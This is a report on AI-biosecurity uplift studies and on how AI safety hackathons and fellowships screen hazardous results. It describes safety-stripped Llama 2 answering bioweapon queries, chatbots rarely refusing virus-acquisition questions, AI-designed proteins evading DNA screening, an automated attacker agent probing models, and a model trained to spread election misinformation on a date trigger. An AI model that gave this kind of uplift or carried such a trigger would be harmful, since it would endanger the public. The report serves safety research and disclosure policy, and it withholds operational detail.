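*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise from an MIT course on preventing catastrophes. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, while anyone with graduate training in science sat out. The groups had one hour to get chatbots to guide them through choosing and obtaining a virus likely to cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with several chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and members could also use search engines on their own devices.

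The chatbots named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and gave practical advice about materials, and only occasionally refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic viruses widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such viruses. They acknowledged that the chatbots of 2023 could not yet show a non-expert how to cause a pandemic reliably. Nobody did any laboratory work, so the exercise tested only whether the students could collect information that looked useful.

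Soice and colleagues describe the test as a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records, and they based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The students had heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they probably knew better what to ask than most beginners.

The screening was also informal. Two of the researchers supervised the session, and the paper mentions no ethics review. Soice and colleagues decided to publish because they thought the problem needed a response and judged the risk tolerable. They thought three of the four viruses were within a non-scientist's reach but unlikely to cause a pandemic if released. The fourth, smallpox, would certainly cause one, but they considered it too difficult for a non-scientist to make. However, they also estimate that releasing one of the three, the 1918 influenza virus, would kill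 a million people in expectation even if it had only a 5% chance of causing a pandemic much milder than the original. With that much potential harm, the low probability is not very reassuring. They also summarised the chatbots' advice in more detail than their warning required.

### A hackathon with a secret checklist

The second exercise was a hackathon with tighter controls, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The 17 participants came from the Boston area and ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out whether a bioterrorist could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The organisers chose this virus because modern flu strains descend from it and have left most people with some immunity. They estimated a roughly 95% chance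 that it would fail to spread.

Participants typed their questions into two versions of Llama 2, a model from Meta that anyone can download. One was Meta's own, and outsiders had altered the other so that it seldom refused. Participants had to make their pretended bad intentions obvious. The organisers reasoned that a future model with good safeguards would refuse such questions, so the difference between the two versions would show what happens when someone removes the safeguards.

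Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer. To score the chat logs, the researchers privately wrote a checklist of what a person would need to know. No participant found everything on any route to the virus, though one came very close. The researchers then asked the altered model for the missing pieces and got all of them. They also found that it could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. A beginner usually can't, and the model's invented facts and citations wasted a lot of the participants' time.

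MIT's Institutional Review Board ruled the study exempt, but such ethics boards protect participants rather than the public. The researchers dealt with the wider danger themselves by removing the key information from the paper's main figure, leaving out the detailed chat logs and choosing quotations to avoid information hazards. Readers with a legitimate interest can ask for more of the logs, and the researchers decide case by case.

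Gopal and colleagues also trained the altered model further on virology papers, and they don't say whether they withheld the resulting version. Withholding it would have made little difference, because the altered model was already public and they found that the extra training had not noticeably improved it.

The checklist was probably the most dangerous document at the event, because experts had written it and it covered several complete routes, whereas even the best chat log had gaps. An organiser who tests for a dangerous ability therefore needs to protect the answer key at least as carefully as the entries.

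The organisers had less control over the participants. Six of the 17 did not keep closely to the instruction to ask only openly malicious questions, even though the event lasted three hours at most. The paper also describes no background checks or promises of confidentiality, and the person who came very close may still remember information that was removed from a figure.

### The missing comparison group

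Neither exercise had a group that used only ordinary web search. This matters because, as *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, argues, anyone who claims that AI models add to the risk of bioterrorism should show that the models provide information people could not easily get elsewhere. A chatbot that explains gunpowder adds no danger, since encyclopedias explain it too. They should also show that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the obstacle is skill or equipment, a better source of information hardly changes the risk.

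The MIT exercises tested neither point. 1a3orn reports that a few web searches turned up most of what had alarmed the researchers in the classroom exercise. The researchers drew up the hackathon checklist from public sources, so experts could evidently find the information without a chatbot. Nobody knows how much of it the 17 participants would have found in three hours with a search engine.

Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection. They replied that they were claiming only that AI models make the information quicker to find and understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". 1a3orn answers that people could have said the same about search engines when those were new, and adds that if the claim is about future models, an experiment on a current one does little to support it.

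One of the paper's authors later accepted much of this criticism in an online discussion. The author agreed that a control group would have made the study more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that the downloadable models of 2023 significantly raised the risk, but maintained that better models would.

The hackathon's only real comparison was between the two versions of the model. It supports the narrower conclusion that someone who removes a model's safeguards gets answers the original would refuse to give. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful, but they were comparing it with a model that kept refusing their requests, not with a search engine.

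Even with a control group, the event would have been too small to reliably measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using an AI system. Suppose the organisers had given nine of the 17 participants a chatbot and the other eight only a search engine. If nobody in the search group had succeeded, five of the nine chatbot users would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and four successes would have fallen just short. Most weekend events that try to measure uplift will have the same problem.

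Secrecy also made the paper harder to check. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the claim that the extra virology training made no difference appeared only in a revised version, after critics had complained about the training, and the paper reports no experiment to support it. The researchers may well have been right, but readers can't tell without the logs. However, secrecy also made it possible to add a control group later, because new participants could not look up the answers in the paper.

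### What controlled studies found by 2026

Two studies from February 2026 made a comparison that the MIT exercises lacked, between novices who had AI models as well as the internet and novices who had only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had novices do physical laboratory work that resembled steps in making a virus.

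| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Measure of success | Accuracy of answers | Completing all three core laboratory tasks |
| With AI models | Just over 17% | 5.2% |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |

On computer-based tasks, novices' accuracy rose about three and a half times when they used AI models. Zhang and colleagues report that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices could spend up to an hour and a half on questions of this kind. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

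AI gave no advantage on one long virology task. The average score was 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. The task had other flaws, including instructions that left out a required section, so the result is only weak evidence that much of AI's benefit lies in finding the right source. If it does, a student report that lists the right sources could give its readers a good part of the same benefit.

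In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Those with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps before failing. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have helped a good deal or slightly hindered. So few people finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but not much evidence against a moderate one.

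Hong and colleagues also found a reason to distrust participants' impressions, which both MIT papers partly relied on. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated how many people with AI would complete the core tasks, predicting 27%, about five times the actual share.

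These studies answer the question better mainly because they had control groups, but also because of how they assigned participants. Hong and colleagues assigned everyone at random, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned those who did the programming tasks, while the ten people who answered the written questions alternated between working with and without AI. Each of the ten can therefore be compared with themselves, though ten is a small sample for generalising about novices.

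Together the two studies partly meet 1a3orn's two demands. The models gave novices knowledge that they failed to find on the web in the same time, so Soice and colleagues were probably right about where chatbots were heading. But knowledge was not the main obstacle at the laboratory bench, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies from the University of Virginia, concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It calls for an experiment that follows AI-assisted designs through to a physical result. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may help more.

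### How the newer studies limited the danger

Hong and colleagues gave participants non-hazardous materials and biologically unconnected tasks, so someone who completed every task would have practised the skills without making anything dangerous. An outside ethics board approved the plan, and participants had biosafety training beforehand. The AI models had some of their safety filters switched off, but participants could use them only during study sessions, on computers that the researchers provided and monitored.

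An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security also commented on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. None of the other three studies reports such a review by people outside the research team. Two of the study's funders had seats on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. The board could presumably also have refused publication, so an organiser who copies this arrangement should consider whether any member would benefit from a reassuring result. Hong and colleagues don't say whether the board asked for changes, so it is unknown whether the review caught any problems.

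Because the tasks were harmless, Hong and colleagues could describe them in detail and publish their analysis code, so readers can check their work much more thoroughly than they can check the MIT hackathon. Harmless substitutes are somewhat less realistic, since success at them doesn't prove that someone could do the dangerous version, but they avoid most of the conflict between safety and openness.

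Zhang and colleagues relied more on confidentiality. Participants agreed not to share the questions, and the paper gives combined results without operational detail. It names no ethics board. The researchers also collected participants' notes and logged most of their conversations with the models, so they would have had possibly hazardous material to protect.

Their most worrying finding about the models' safeguards is that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure is uncertain because it comes from an analysis of what participants wrote about their work, so it includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. Participants still got many useful answers, which suggests that an organiser can't rely on a chatbot's refusals to keep dangerous material out of an event.

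### Weak evidence can still be dangerous

If one of the 17 people at the hackathon had found everything on the checklist, this would not have shown that the chatbot was more useful than a search engine, because there was no control group. But the lack of a control group would not have made the chat log any less useful to a criminal, who only needs the answer to be right. The students' library script is similar. A wording that fools one assistant proves little about AI assistants in general, but it still moves a borrower up the queue.

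The lack of a control group weakens the exercise's result and also leaves reviewers unsure how dangerous it is to publish. Publishing the material adds little risk if a beginner could find it with an hour of searching, but may add much more otherwise. 1a3orn's searches suggest that much of the classroom material was easy to find piece by piece. A finished list could still be more dangerous than the scattered facts, because it saves the reader the work of deciding which facts matter and which are wrong.

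An organiser could test this before publishing by giving a few beginners the same question, the same amount of time and only a search engine. So small a test could not establish how much chatbots help, but it could show that a supposedly rare finding is common. The organiser would also have to protect the beginners' notes, so for a question as dangerous as the one at MIT, withholding the details without running the test would be safer.

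The public also gains less from publication when the evidence is weak. A convincing result can justify some risk because people can act on it. The best argument for publishing the classroom exercise is that early warnings are often weak and can lead to better research. Both of the 2026 teams cite it, although they might have run their studies anyway. 1a3orn complains that policy papers also cited it, as if it had shown that chatbots make biological weapons easier to obtain than other sources of information do.

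Either way, Soice and colleagues could have given the warning without publishing the details. They could have reported that three groups of non-scientists had collected worrying answers within an hour, and shown the answers privately to people who could judge them. That would have justified a controlled trial about as well, while revealing less to anyone with bad intentions.

Even after reviewers have removed every detail, a paper can still draw people's attention to a harmful possibility. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper is an attention hazard of this kind, but they published it because they thought that hiding the finding would make it harder to develop safeguards. Gopal and colleagues' reply to their critics raises the same problem. If people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible, publishing a prediction that it soon will be feasible could encourage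 them. The laboratory trial probably carries less of this risk, because its main finding is that about 19 out of 20 beginners failed at a harmless version of the work, with or without AI.

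## How Apart Research has screened its weekend AI hackathons

Unlike the organisers of the MIT exercises, Apart Research lets its hackathon teams choose their own projects, so reviewers have to judge results that nobody planned. Apart described its safeguards in more detail in 2026 than in 2024, but it does not appear to have published how many projects it has withheld or redacted as hazardous. Most of the evidence therefore concerns what Apart intended to do and what individual teams chose to release.

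### Size and schedule

Apart's hackathons have grown quickly. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* (2025) counts 45 hackathons, more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports by November 2025, or about 11 reports per event. By April 2026 there had been more than 55 events and 7,000 participants, according to Kamil, who runs operations at Apart. The January 2026 hackathon on manipulation drew 70 entries and the April one on biosecurity drew more than 85, so reviewers had at least six times as much to read for each as for an average earlier event.

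Most hackathons run online and at several local sites at once. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI safety* puts the cost of one site in Colombia at about $104 per participant and $310 per finished report, which implies about 33 people and 11 reports. The organiser spent about $330 of the budget on AI tools, including two that write code. The organiser believed that no other site at that hackathon had expert mentors available all weekend. If that is right, teams at other sites that became worried about their results may at times have had no expert on site to consult.

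Reviewers have little time. Entries to the May 2024 hackathon on AI and democracy were due at 4 a.m. Central European Time on Monday, and an award ceremony with talks by the teams was scheduled for 5 p.m. on Wednesday. This left 61 hours to read the entries, choose winners and decide whether any entry contained something too dangerous to present. That was manageable for the 23 entries received. iGEM's estimate for reviewers in the study by Greene and colleagues was a little over an hour per entry. At that rate, one person would need more than two working weeks to read 85 entries.

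### Demonstrating threats to democracy in May 2024

Apart wanted the teams at this event to build working examples of threats, so a ban on dangerous topics would have made little sense. The suggestions in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society* included a language model that changes its behaviour on election day, AI agents that skew opinion polls, and legislative proposals that look uncontroversial but indirectly advance harmful policies.

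The announcement addressed hazards under the heading "What if my research seems too risky to share?" Apart acknowledged that projects could pose a risk if someone spread them irresponsibly. It encouraged teams to propose concrete ways to reduce the risks they demonstrated, and said it followed its Responsible Disclosure Policy at all its events and whenever it published research.

The announcement mentions a policy but does not describe what it required. Newcomers could not learn from it whether to contact Apart before uploading code, who would decide what to withhold, or how long a decision would take. The advice to propose remedies is useful, but a remedy protects people only once someone adopts it, and a team can publish an attack months before that happens.

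Apart publicised all four winning projects and invited readers to look at the research and the code. One team tested whether it could undo a method for making AI models forget hazardous knowledge. Another entrant built a tool that spots misinformation and drafts two replies, one to counter it and one to amplify it. A third team showed how AI could flood US government agencies with fake public comments, and built a tool that puts the comments on a letterhead with a real organisation's logo. The last team trained models to behave normally until an election approached and then spread misinformation. It also published sample conversations.

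The judges' published comments are friendly and focus on the quality of the research. One judge praised the creator of the misinformation tool for showing its dual use so early. Another commended the election team for careful documentation and for providing samples. None of the comments on the winners discusses whether to withhold anything. The judges wrote them as feedback to the teams, so Apart may have discussed hazards separately. Still, the comments suggest that a team could expect praise for releasing more material.

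The case for releasing the fake-comment tool seems weaker than the case for releasing the research behind it. The team had shown its comments to 38 people, who were often unsure which were genuine. That result was enough to warn the agencies, which did not need a public copy of the tool to act on the warning. But a competent programmer could probably have built something similar, so withholding the tool would mainly have stopped people who lacked the skill or patience.

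### Measuring manipulation in January 2026

Apart's January 2026 hackathon was about detecting and measuring manipulation by AI systems. A tool that measures manipulation can also help someone improve it, even though measuring sounds safer than demonstrating attacks. Apart Research's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, the invitation for the Berlin site, suggested benchmarks that measure how persuasive or deceptive a model is under realistic conditions. A benchmark is a standard test that gives each model a score. Like the students' library script, these scores can be used for good or harm. A developer can use them to find a manipulative model and fix it, but a fraudster can use them to choose the most persuasive one.

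Apart Research told participants that they would submit open-source benchmarks and detection tools, and promised the best teams a place at the Paris workshop. Anyone can read, copy and change open-source work, which lets other researchers check and improve it. But if an organiser promises in advance that work will be open and that winners will present it, a reviewer who finds a hazard can't withhold the work without breaking one of those promises.

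Apart's policy presumably covered this event too, since Apart had said in 2024 that it applied to all its hackathons. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues wrote afterwards that the format had worked well and produced valuable research on a neglected subject. In their short account, they give the numbers of participants, projects and countries but do not mention hazard review, so readers cannot tell from it whether reviewers found the 70 projects harmless, changed some of them or did not look for hazards.

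### The April 2026 biosecurity hackathon

Apart ran the AIxBio Hackathon on April 24–26, 2026, with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub and BlueDot Impact, which offers courses on AI safety and biosecurity. Participants worked online or at sites in London, Berlin and San Francisco. They could build tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA, give early warning of pandemics, help biosecurity staff with their work, or secure tabletop machines that make DNA. Kamil announced that participants needed no biosecurity experience.

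Before the hackathon, the organisers described their safeguards in a proposal for a talk at CyberBio26, a workshop on security at the intersection of computing and biology. They wrote a summary of the talk after the hackathon, and it appears in CyberBio26's *Program*. The table compares the proposal with the summary.

| Safeguard | Proposal before the event | Summary afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No tracks that directly stress-test biosafety measures | Already decided | Lists the same four tracks |
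| Session on responsible disclosure and information hazards | Planned | Not mentioned |
| Review for information hazards before publication | Planned | No results given |
| Restrictions on code and data that make misuse easier | Planned | No number given |
| Expert judging | More than 40 judges expected | More than 220 reviews by more than 40 reviewers |

Expert judging is the only safeguard with a published result, which gives the number of reviews but not the number of hazards found. The organisers may have used the other safeguards without reporting the results, since the summary is only one paragraph long. They also promised to discuss lessons from running an open event on dual-use topics, and may have given more detail in the talk.

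The 220 reviews may not have covered hazards. According to the proposal, judges scored entries on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The proposal lists the information hazard review separately and does not identify who conducted it. Entries averaged about 2.6 reviews each, so even if the judges did look for hazards, there was roughly an even chance that nobody on an entry's panel would have shared a concern held by a quarter of experts.

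The standard for restricting code and data also leaves a lot to judgement. The organisers planned to restrict anything that reviewers flagged as "lowering barriers to misuse". Almost any good tool lowers a barrier for somebody, so reviewers would have to decide when the effect is large enough to justify restriction. Experts in the study by Greene and colleagues disagreed widely on similar questions.

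The organisers planned to review entries before publishing them. However, *AI x Bio Hackathon*, the invitation for the London site, lists demonstrations and feedback at the end of Sunday's programme, so a team could explain a dangerous idea to other attendees before anyone had reviewed its report. A mentor could catch some of these cases by speaking to each team on Sunday morning, without reading any code.

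Work could also continue after the weekend outside Apart's fellowship. Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026) offered the winning team in Berlin three months of round-the-clock access to a workspace and laboratory. The invitation does not describe the laboratory or any supervision. A review of the team's weekend report would not cover its later work there.

### Advice for participants

BlueDot Impact gives its hackathon participants advice that could help them notice a hazard themselves. Its *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity* warns about tests of whether AI can assist with dangerous biology, AI agents that use biological tools, red-teaming of biosecurity measures, and detailed attack scenarios. It suggests that before creating a tool or dataset, people ask who would benefit if it became public. Like iGEM's safety form, it puts the question in ordinary words.

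The advice also covers the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a risky action to happen when any one of many people can take it alone. If 24 people decide against a risky project and a 25th goes ahead, the project still happens. If 25 teams independently find the same hazardous result, and each has a 4% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one team publishes is 1 − 0.96^25, or about 64%.

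Central review before publication addresses this problem well if teams wait for it. Organisers can keep a report off their own website, but a student can still publish it on a code-sharing site within minutes. Organisers of large open events therefore depend on participants knowing the rule and choosing to follow it.

BlueDot Impact considers experienced mentors the most important safeguard, because they have seen projects go wrong and know people who can help. It also tells people to ask if they are unsure whether a project is dual-use. This is sensible advice, but like self-declaration, it fails when a newcomer sees no risk.

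### Capiti and the excluded tracks

The organisers had ruled out tracks that would directly stress-test biosafety measures, but one of the three overall winners found that existing screening tools missed some AI-designed variants of known hazardous proteins. *Bypassing Current Biosecurity Screens with AI Designed Proteins and Closing the Gap*, by Noon and Oualline, describes Capiti, a small device that monitors a DNA-making machine and stops it if the product looks dangerous. Noon and Oualline designed the variants with existing AI software, then trained Capiti to recognise them.

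Nobody made any of these proteins. Noon and Oualline wrote that a laboratory test would be the best way to find out whether the variants work, but ruled it out because of the danger. This was the right decision, though it leaves the main result uncertain, because a screening tool that lets through a variant that doesn't work has not missed a hazard.

The winning project did not necessarily break the organisers' rule, which covered tracks rather than individual projects. The track on DNA screening invited people to test existing tools, and it is hard to test a hazard-detection tool without using hazardous examples. Another overall winner, SplitScreen, measured how well screening detects disguised orders. The organisers may also have used "biosafety" in the narrower sense of protection against accidents, in which case the rule did not cover screening for deliberate misuse.

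Excluding the tracks probably still reduced the number of attack projects, because a student looking for an idea on Friday evening is more likely to choose one the organisers suggest than one they left out. But work on defences could also produce information useful to attackers, so the organisers still needed to review the entries.

The weakness the team studied was already public. In 2025, Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reported that researchers had used AI to alter hazardous proteins so that screening software missed them, and that patches could help the software catch them. Nonlinear's procedure favours publishing a finding that is already this widely known. The case for publishing new details, such as which variants a particular tool misses, is weaker because an attacker who knows only that screening is imperfect still has to find a gap.

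Noon and Oualline published the project's source code and trained detection models but kept the library of protein variants private, offering to consider sharing it if further checks showed that it was harmless. In a short statement on dual use, they argued that the variants added little risk because other people could easily recreate them with existing software, but they still withheld the library, "erring on the side of safety".

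Keeping the variants private was reasonable even if they are as easy to recreate as the team believed, because doing so provides little protection in that case but also has little downside. It prevents more harm if recreating them takes more skill than the team realised. A reviewer would also want to know whether the published code makes the private data easier to recreate, because that would make withholding the data less effective.

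The trained models deserve a separate check because anyone who has a copy of a detector can privately test ways to get past it, just as a spammer with a copy of an email filter can rewrite a message until it gets through. The team expected the models to have little or no potential for misuse, since their purpose is to stop dangerous work. Publishing them also lets other people find their faults and use them for protection, and this benefit may well outweigh the risk for a weekend prototype that nobody has installed on a real machine.

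Apart does not appear to have published its hazard review of Capiti. The organisers evidently thought the project was acceptable to publicise, because they chose it as a winner and it appeared at CyberBio26 with a description that mentioned both the attack and the defence. It is unclear whether hazard reviewers asked for changes or saw the withheld variants.

The team reported its decision to withhold the variants in its submission, so a review after submission did not cause that decision, although the disclosure session or a mentor may have. The team also described the software there as ready to install, so the code was apparently public before the judges had read about it. This doesn't show that screening failed, because someone may have advised the team during the weekend, and reviewers may later have read the code and found nothing they would have restricted. A publicly available submission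 is similarly poor evidence of a failure, because it may have passed the review.

### Four kinds of hazardous material

A second project from the event, *Biorisk-gym* (Dalal, Kasarla and Laino, 2026), separates the kinds of hazardous material that a test of AI models can produce. It is an automated test of whether AI models would help someone plan a biological attack. One model plays an attacker who keeps asking for help, the model under test replies, and a third model scores each reply. The team tested three models on 12 scenarios with six turns each, and spent $15 on model access.

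Dalal and colleagues identify four kinds of hazard. These are easier to see in a harmless version of the test, where one AI model tries to trick a library's assistant into moving a borrower up the waiting list.

| Material | Library version | Why it could be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | A list of what the borrower needs to find out, in order | They set out a plan that someone else can reuse |
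| Scoring rubrics | A description of what a successful trick must contain | They tell an attacker what to look for |
| Transcripts | The full conversations, including the tricks that worked | They may contain harmful answers that nobody had written down before |
| The attacking agent | The AI model that thinks up new tricks | It can keep producing attacks after the test is over |

The scoring rubrics resemble the secret checklist at the MIT hackathon. A team may publish a rubric without considering the risk because it contains no attack and looks like a marking scheme. A team may also overlook the attacking agent. If it deletes every harmful transcript but publishes the agent, other people can use the agent to generate new ones.

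Dalal and colleagues kept their code, testing materials, transcripts and detailed results in a private repository and gave Apart access, so Apart could inspect the hazardous material without publishing it. Their public report describes the method and gives average scores. Capiti's report does not mention giving Apart access to the withheld variants. Private access also adds risk, since each additional person who can open the files could leak them.

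The decision to keep the material private also makes the report harder to check. Each reply receives scores from 1 to 4 for engagement, specificity and accuracy, and the formula combines them:

uplift score = engagement × (specificity + accuracy) / 32

The lowest possible score is 1 × (1 + 1) / 32, or 0.0625, yet the report gives one model an average of 0.047. Perhaps the team scored refusals as zero without saying so. The report is also inconsistent about which AI model played the attacker and which played the judge. An outside reader can't resolve either point, though someone with access to the code could probably resolve both in a few minutes.

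The score's name is also misleading, because the test doesn't measure uplift in the usual sense. No human attempts a task, and the test makes no comparison with people who use only the internet. The team acknowledged that a weak judge could score a plausible but wrong answer as real help, and did not claim that the prototype could prove a model dangerous.

The students also considered who should keep such material in the long term. AI companies could keep it secret, but might design tests that their own models pass. A government could use its existing systems for classified material, but might be too slow to test every new model. A company that sold the test would have money to maintain it, but also a commercial reason to reveal more about it. A non-profit would be independent of the AI companies, but a single leak could expose everything. Dalal and colleagues favour dividing the material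 among different institutions, which they expect to take years to set up.

A weekend event is too short to wait for that, so Apart or the students have to look after the files. If a team develops its prototype further, someone has to reconsider the arrangements, because a better attacker and a more accurate rubric would be more dangerous if they leaked.

These two careful teams may not be typical of the 85, since one won the event and the other was unusually interested in information hazards. Both reports have a separate statement about the use of AI language models, which suggests that Apart's template asked for one. The reports discuss misuse under different headings and at very different lengths, so it is less clear that every team had to discuss it.

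### Projects kept private

Apart Research has reported how many projects were kept private for at least one event. After a hackathon on AI safety start-ups, it wrote that it had left two projects out of its account because people had asked to keep them private. Apart hoped the projects would become companies, so the reason was apparently commercial. A count of private projects from AIxBio could therefore also be misleading without the reasons for keeping them private.

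Apart could publish screening numbers without revealing the hazards. For example, it could say that reviewers flagged six projects, withheld code from two and asked one team to contact a software maker, without naming any of the projects. It could also say how many teams restricted their own work before the review. Otherwise, Capiti and Biorisk-gym would look like projects the reviewers caught, when both teams had decided on their restrictions before submitting.

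### Signups and submissions

More than 550 people signed up for AIxBio, and the event produced more than 85 submissions. Most submissions presumably had several authors, so the number of people who dropped out can't be calculated from these figures.

The May 2024 hackathon is a better comparison because Apart also counted the people who submitted something. It had 153 signups, about 60 submitters and 23 entries, so entries averaged 2.6 authors and about 39% of signups finished a project. If AIxBio teams were the same size, about 220 people finished, or 40% of signups.

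Apart's other events also had far more people than entries. The figures for the event on deception come from *Finding deception in language models*.

| Hackathon | People | Entries | People per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and democracy | 153 signups | 23 | 6.7 |
| Deception by AI | 189 participants | 21 | 9.0 |
| AI safety start-ups | 101 signups | 11 | 9.2 |
| Manipulation by AI | 500+ participants | 70 | about 7.1 |
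| AIxBio | 550+ signups | 85+ | about 6.5 |

AIxBio had the fewest people per entry, even with a planned disclosure session and hazard review, so the table shows no sign that an unusual number of people dropped out. This is not evidence that safeguards help people finish, because the events had different topics, prizes and team sizes, some figures count signups while others count participants, and AI tools had made projects much easier to complete by 2026.

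People leave hackathons for many reasons, such as having an exam, failing to find a team, or discovering that their idea doesn't work. The hazard review came after the deadline, so it could have caused people to leave only if they expected trouble from it. The disclosure session could have persuaded a team to drop a dangerous project, but the organisers might have wanted that.

The gap between signups and submissions also leaves out people who read about the restrictions and never registered, and teams that swapped a risky idea for a safer one. If safeguards kept away 100 people who would all have registered and finished, the share of signups who finished would fall from about 49% to 40%, and an organiser who saw only the 40% could not tell why.

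Apart could learn more by emailing people who registered but submitted nothing and asking them to choose their main reason from a short list. It could also ask teams whether they had changed projects because of a possible hazard. The answers would at least distinguish students who were afraid to submit from those who had other reasons, such as an exam.

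## How AI safety fellowships decide what to publish

The best projects from Apart's hackathons can continue in a fellowship, where the team has months instead of days and someone follows the work. This gives the programme more chances to notice a hazard and more time to decide how to handle it, but it also gives the team time to turn a rough demonstration into a reliable tool.

### Selection, supervision and time

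MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, ran a ten-week fellowship that ended on December 4, 2026. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, this cohort was the first with a biosecurity track. Applicants filled in a form, then did tests and interviews that varied by subject. MATS expects mentors to spend at least an hour a week with each fellow, so a fellow should get at least ten hours of an expert's time.

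Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship that is open to people regardless of previous experience. Fellows mostly use public models and services rather than the company's own systems, which limits what they could leak, but they could still discover something dangerous. They also have much more money than a hackathon team, because Anthropic provides about $15,000 a month for computing.

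SPAR is a part-time, remote, three-month programme in which experienced researchers propose projects and choose people to work on them. It asks these mentors to provide 2 to 10 hours of supervision a week. A mentor is well placed to notice a hazard, but also wanted the project done. SPAR accepts biosecurity projects but usually not laboratory work. This restriction prevents laboratory accidents, but computational work can still produce hazardous findings.

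Apart selects fellows by their hackathon entries. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community* reports that the top 5–20% of projects go on to a preliminary stage called the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants then join a fellowship of 12 to 24 weeks. At those rates, a hackathon with 85 entries would lead to about two to seven fellowship projects, few enough for someone to read all the code. However, the topics include cybersecurity and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and project managers provide most of the support, with little involvement from experts. A project manager may not know enough biology, for example, to notice that a result is dangerous.

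Many mentors work at AI companies, and a company may want to review a paper before the company's name appears on it. This review could catch something the mentor missed, but the company also has a commercial interest in the paper's content.

### The rules each programme has published

MATS has published the most specific instructions. *Research Plan* (2024) required that summer's fellows to submit a plan of about two to five pages by July 19. If fellows or their mentors believed the plan would contain information hazards, they had to tell a named staff member as soon as possible and discuss another format. Involving the mentor makes this safer than relying on newcomers to report hazards themselves. The marking scheme also included a question about whether the plan raised dual-use or information hazard concerns and how the fellow would reduce them. This was one of six questions in a part worth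 40 of the 100 points.

MATS's instructions do more to keep hazardous information out of research plans than out of results. Fellows were allowed to publish their plans, and MATS sometimes showed them to outside funders, which is presumably why it worried about what they contained. The instructions don't cover what happens if a fellow finds something hazardous in the last week, or who decides what to do with the paper. In 2026 MATS still required a report halfway through the project on the risk it addresses, how it would help and what it would produce. The public description of that report doesn't mention hazards, though the current marking scheme may.

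Apart Research has rules for its fellows but doesn't appear to have published them. In a funding application from about early 2024, Apart wrote that fellows share their work by default, subject to an information hazard policy. It listed information hazards first among the ways it could fail, and planned to have people inside and outside the organisation review work for them. It also mentioned two papers with restricted access, without giving the reason. Apart's *Follow the Lab Agreement* lists information hazards among the subjects its agreement with fellows covers. People read the agreement in a form they receive after Apart invites them, so a student deciding whether to enter can't easily find out who would judge her paper.

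Another difficulty is that Apart's teams prepare work to share before the fellowship's closer supervision begins. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, teams first spend about two weeks turning their hackathon entry into a polished post. The post also serves as an application, so a team that leaves out its most impressive result for safety may hurt its chances.

Neither Anthropic nor SPAR appears to have published a rule about fellows' hazardous results.

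| Programme | Published rule | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Report information hazards in the research plan (2024) | Staff discuss the plan's format; nobody named for the paper | Early in the research, for the plan |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | None found | Not stated | Not stated |
| SPAR | None found | Mentor chooses the project; nobody named for the results | Not stated |
| Apart Fellowship | Mentions a policy without giving its text | Reviewers inside and outside Apart, as planned in 2024 | Not stated |

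Rules about who reviews a paper don't have to be secret, since they reveal nothing about what is in it. Conjecture, an AI company, wrote its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) for its own staff, but the policy is public and names who decides.

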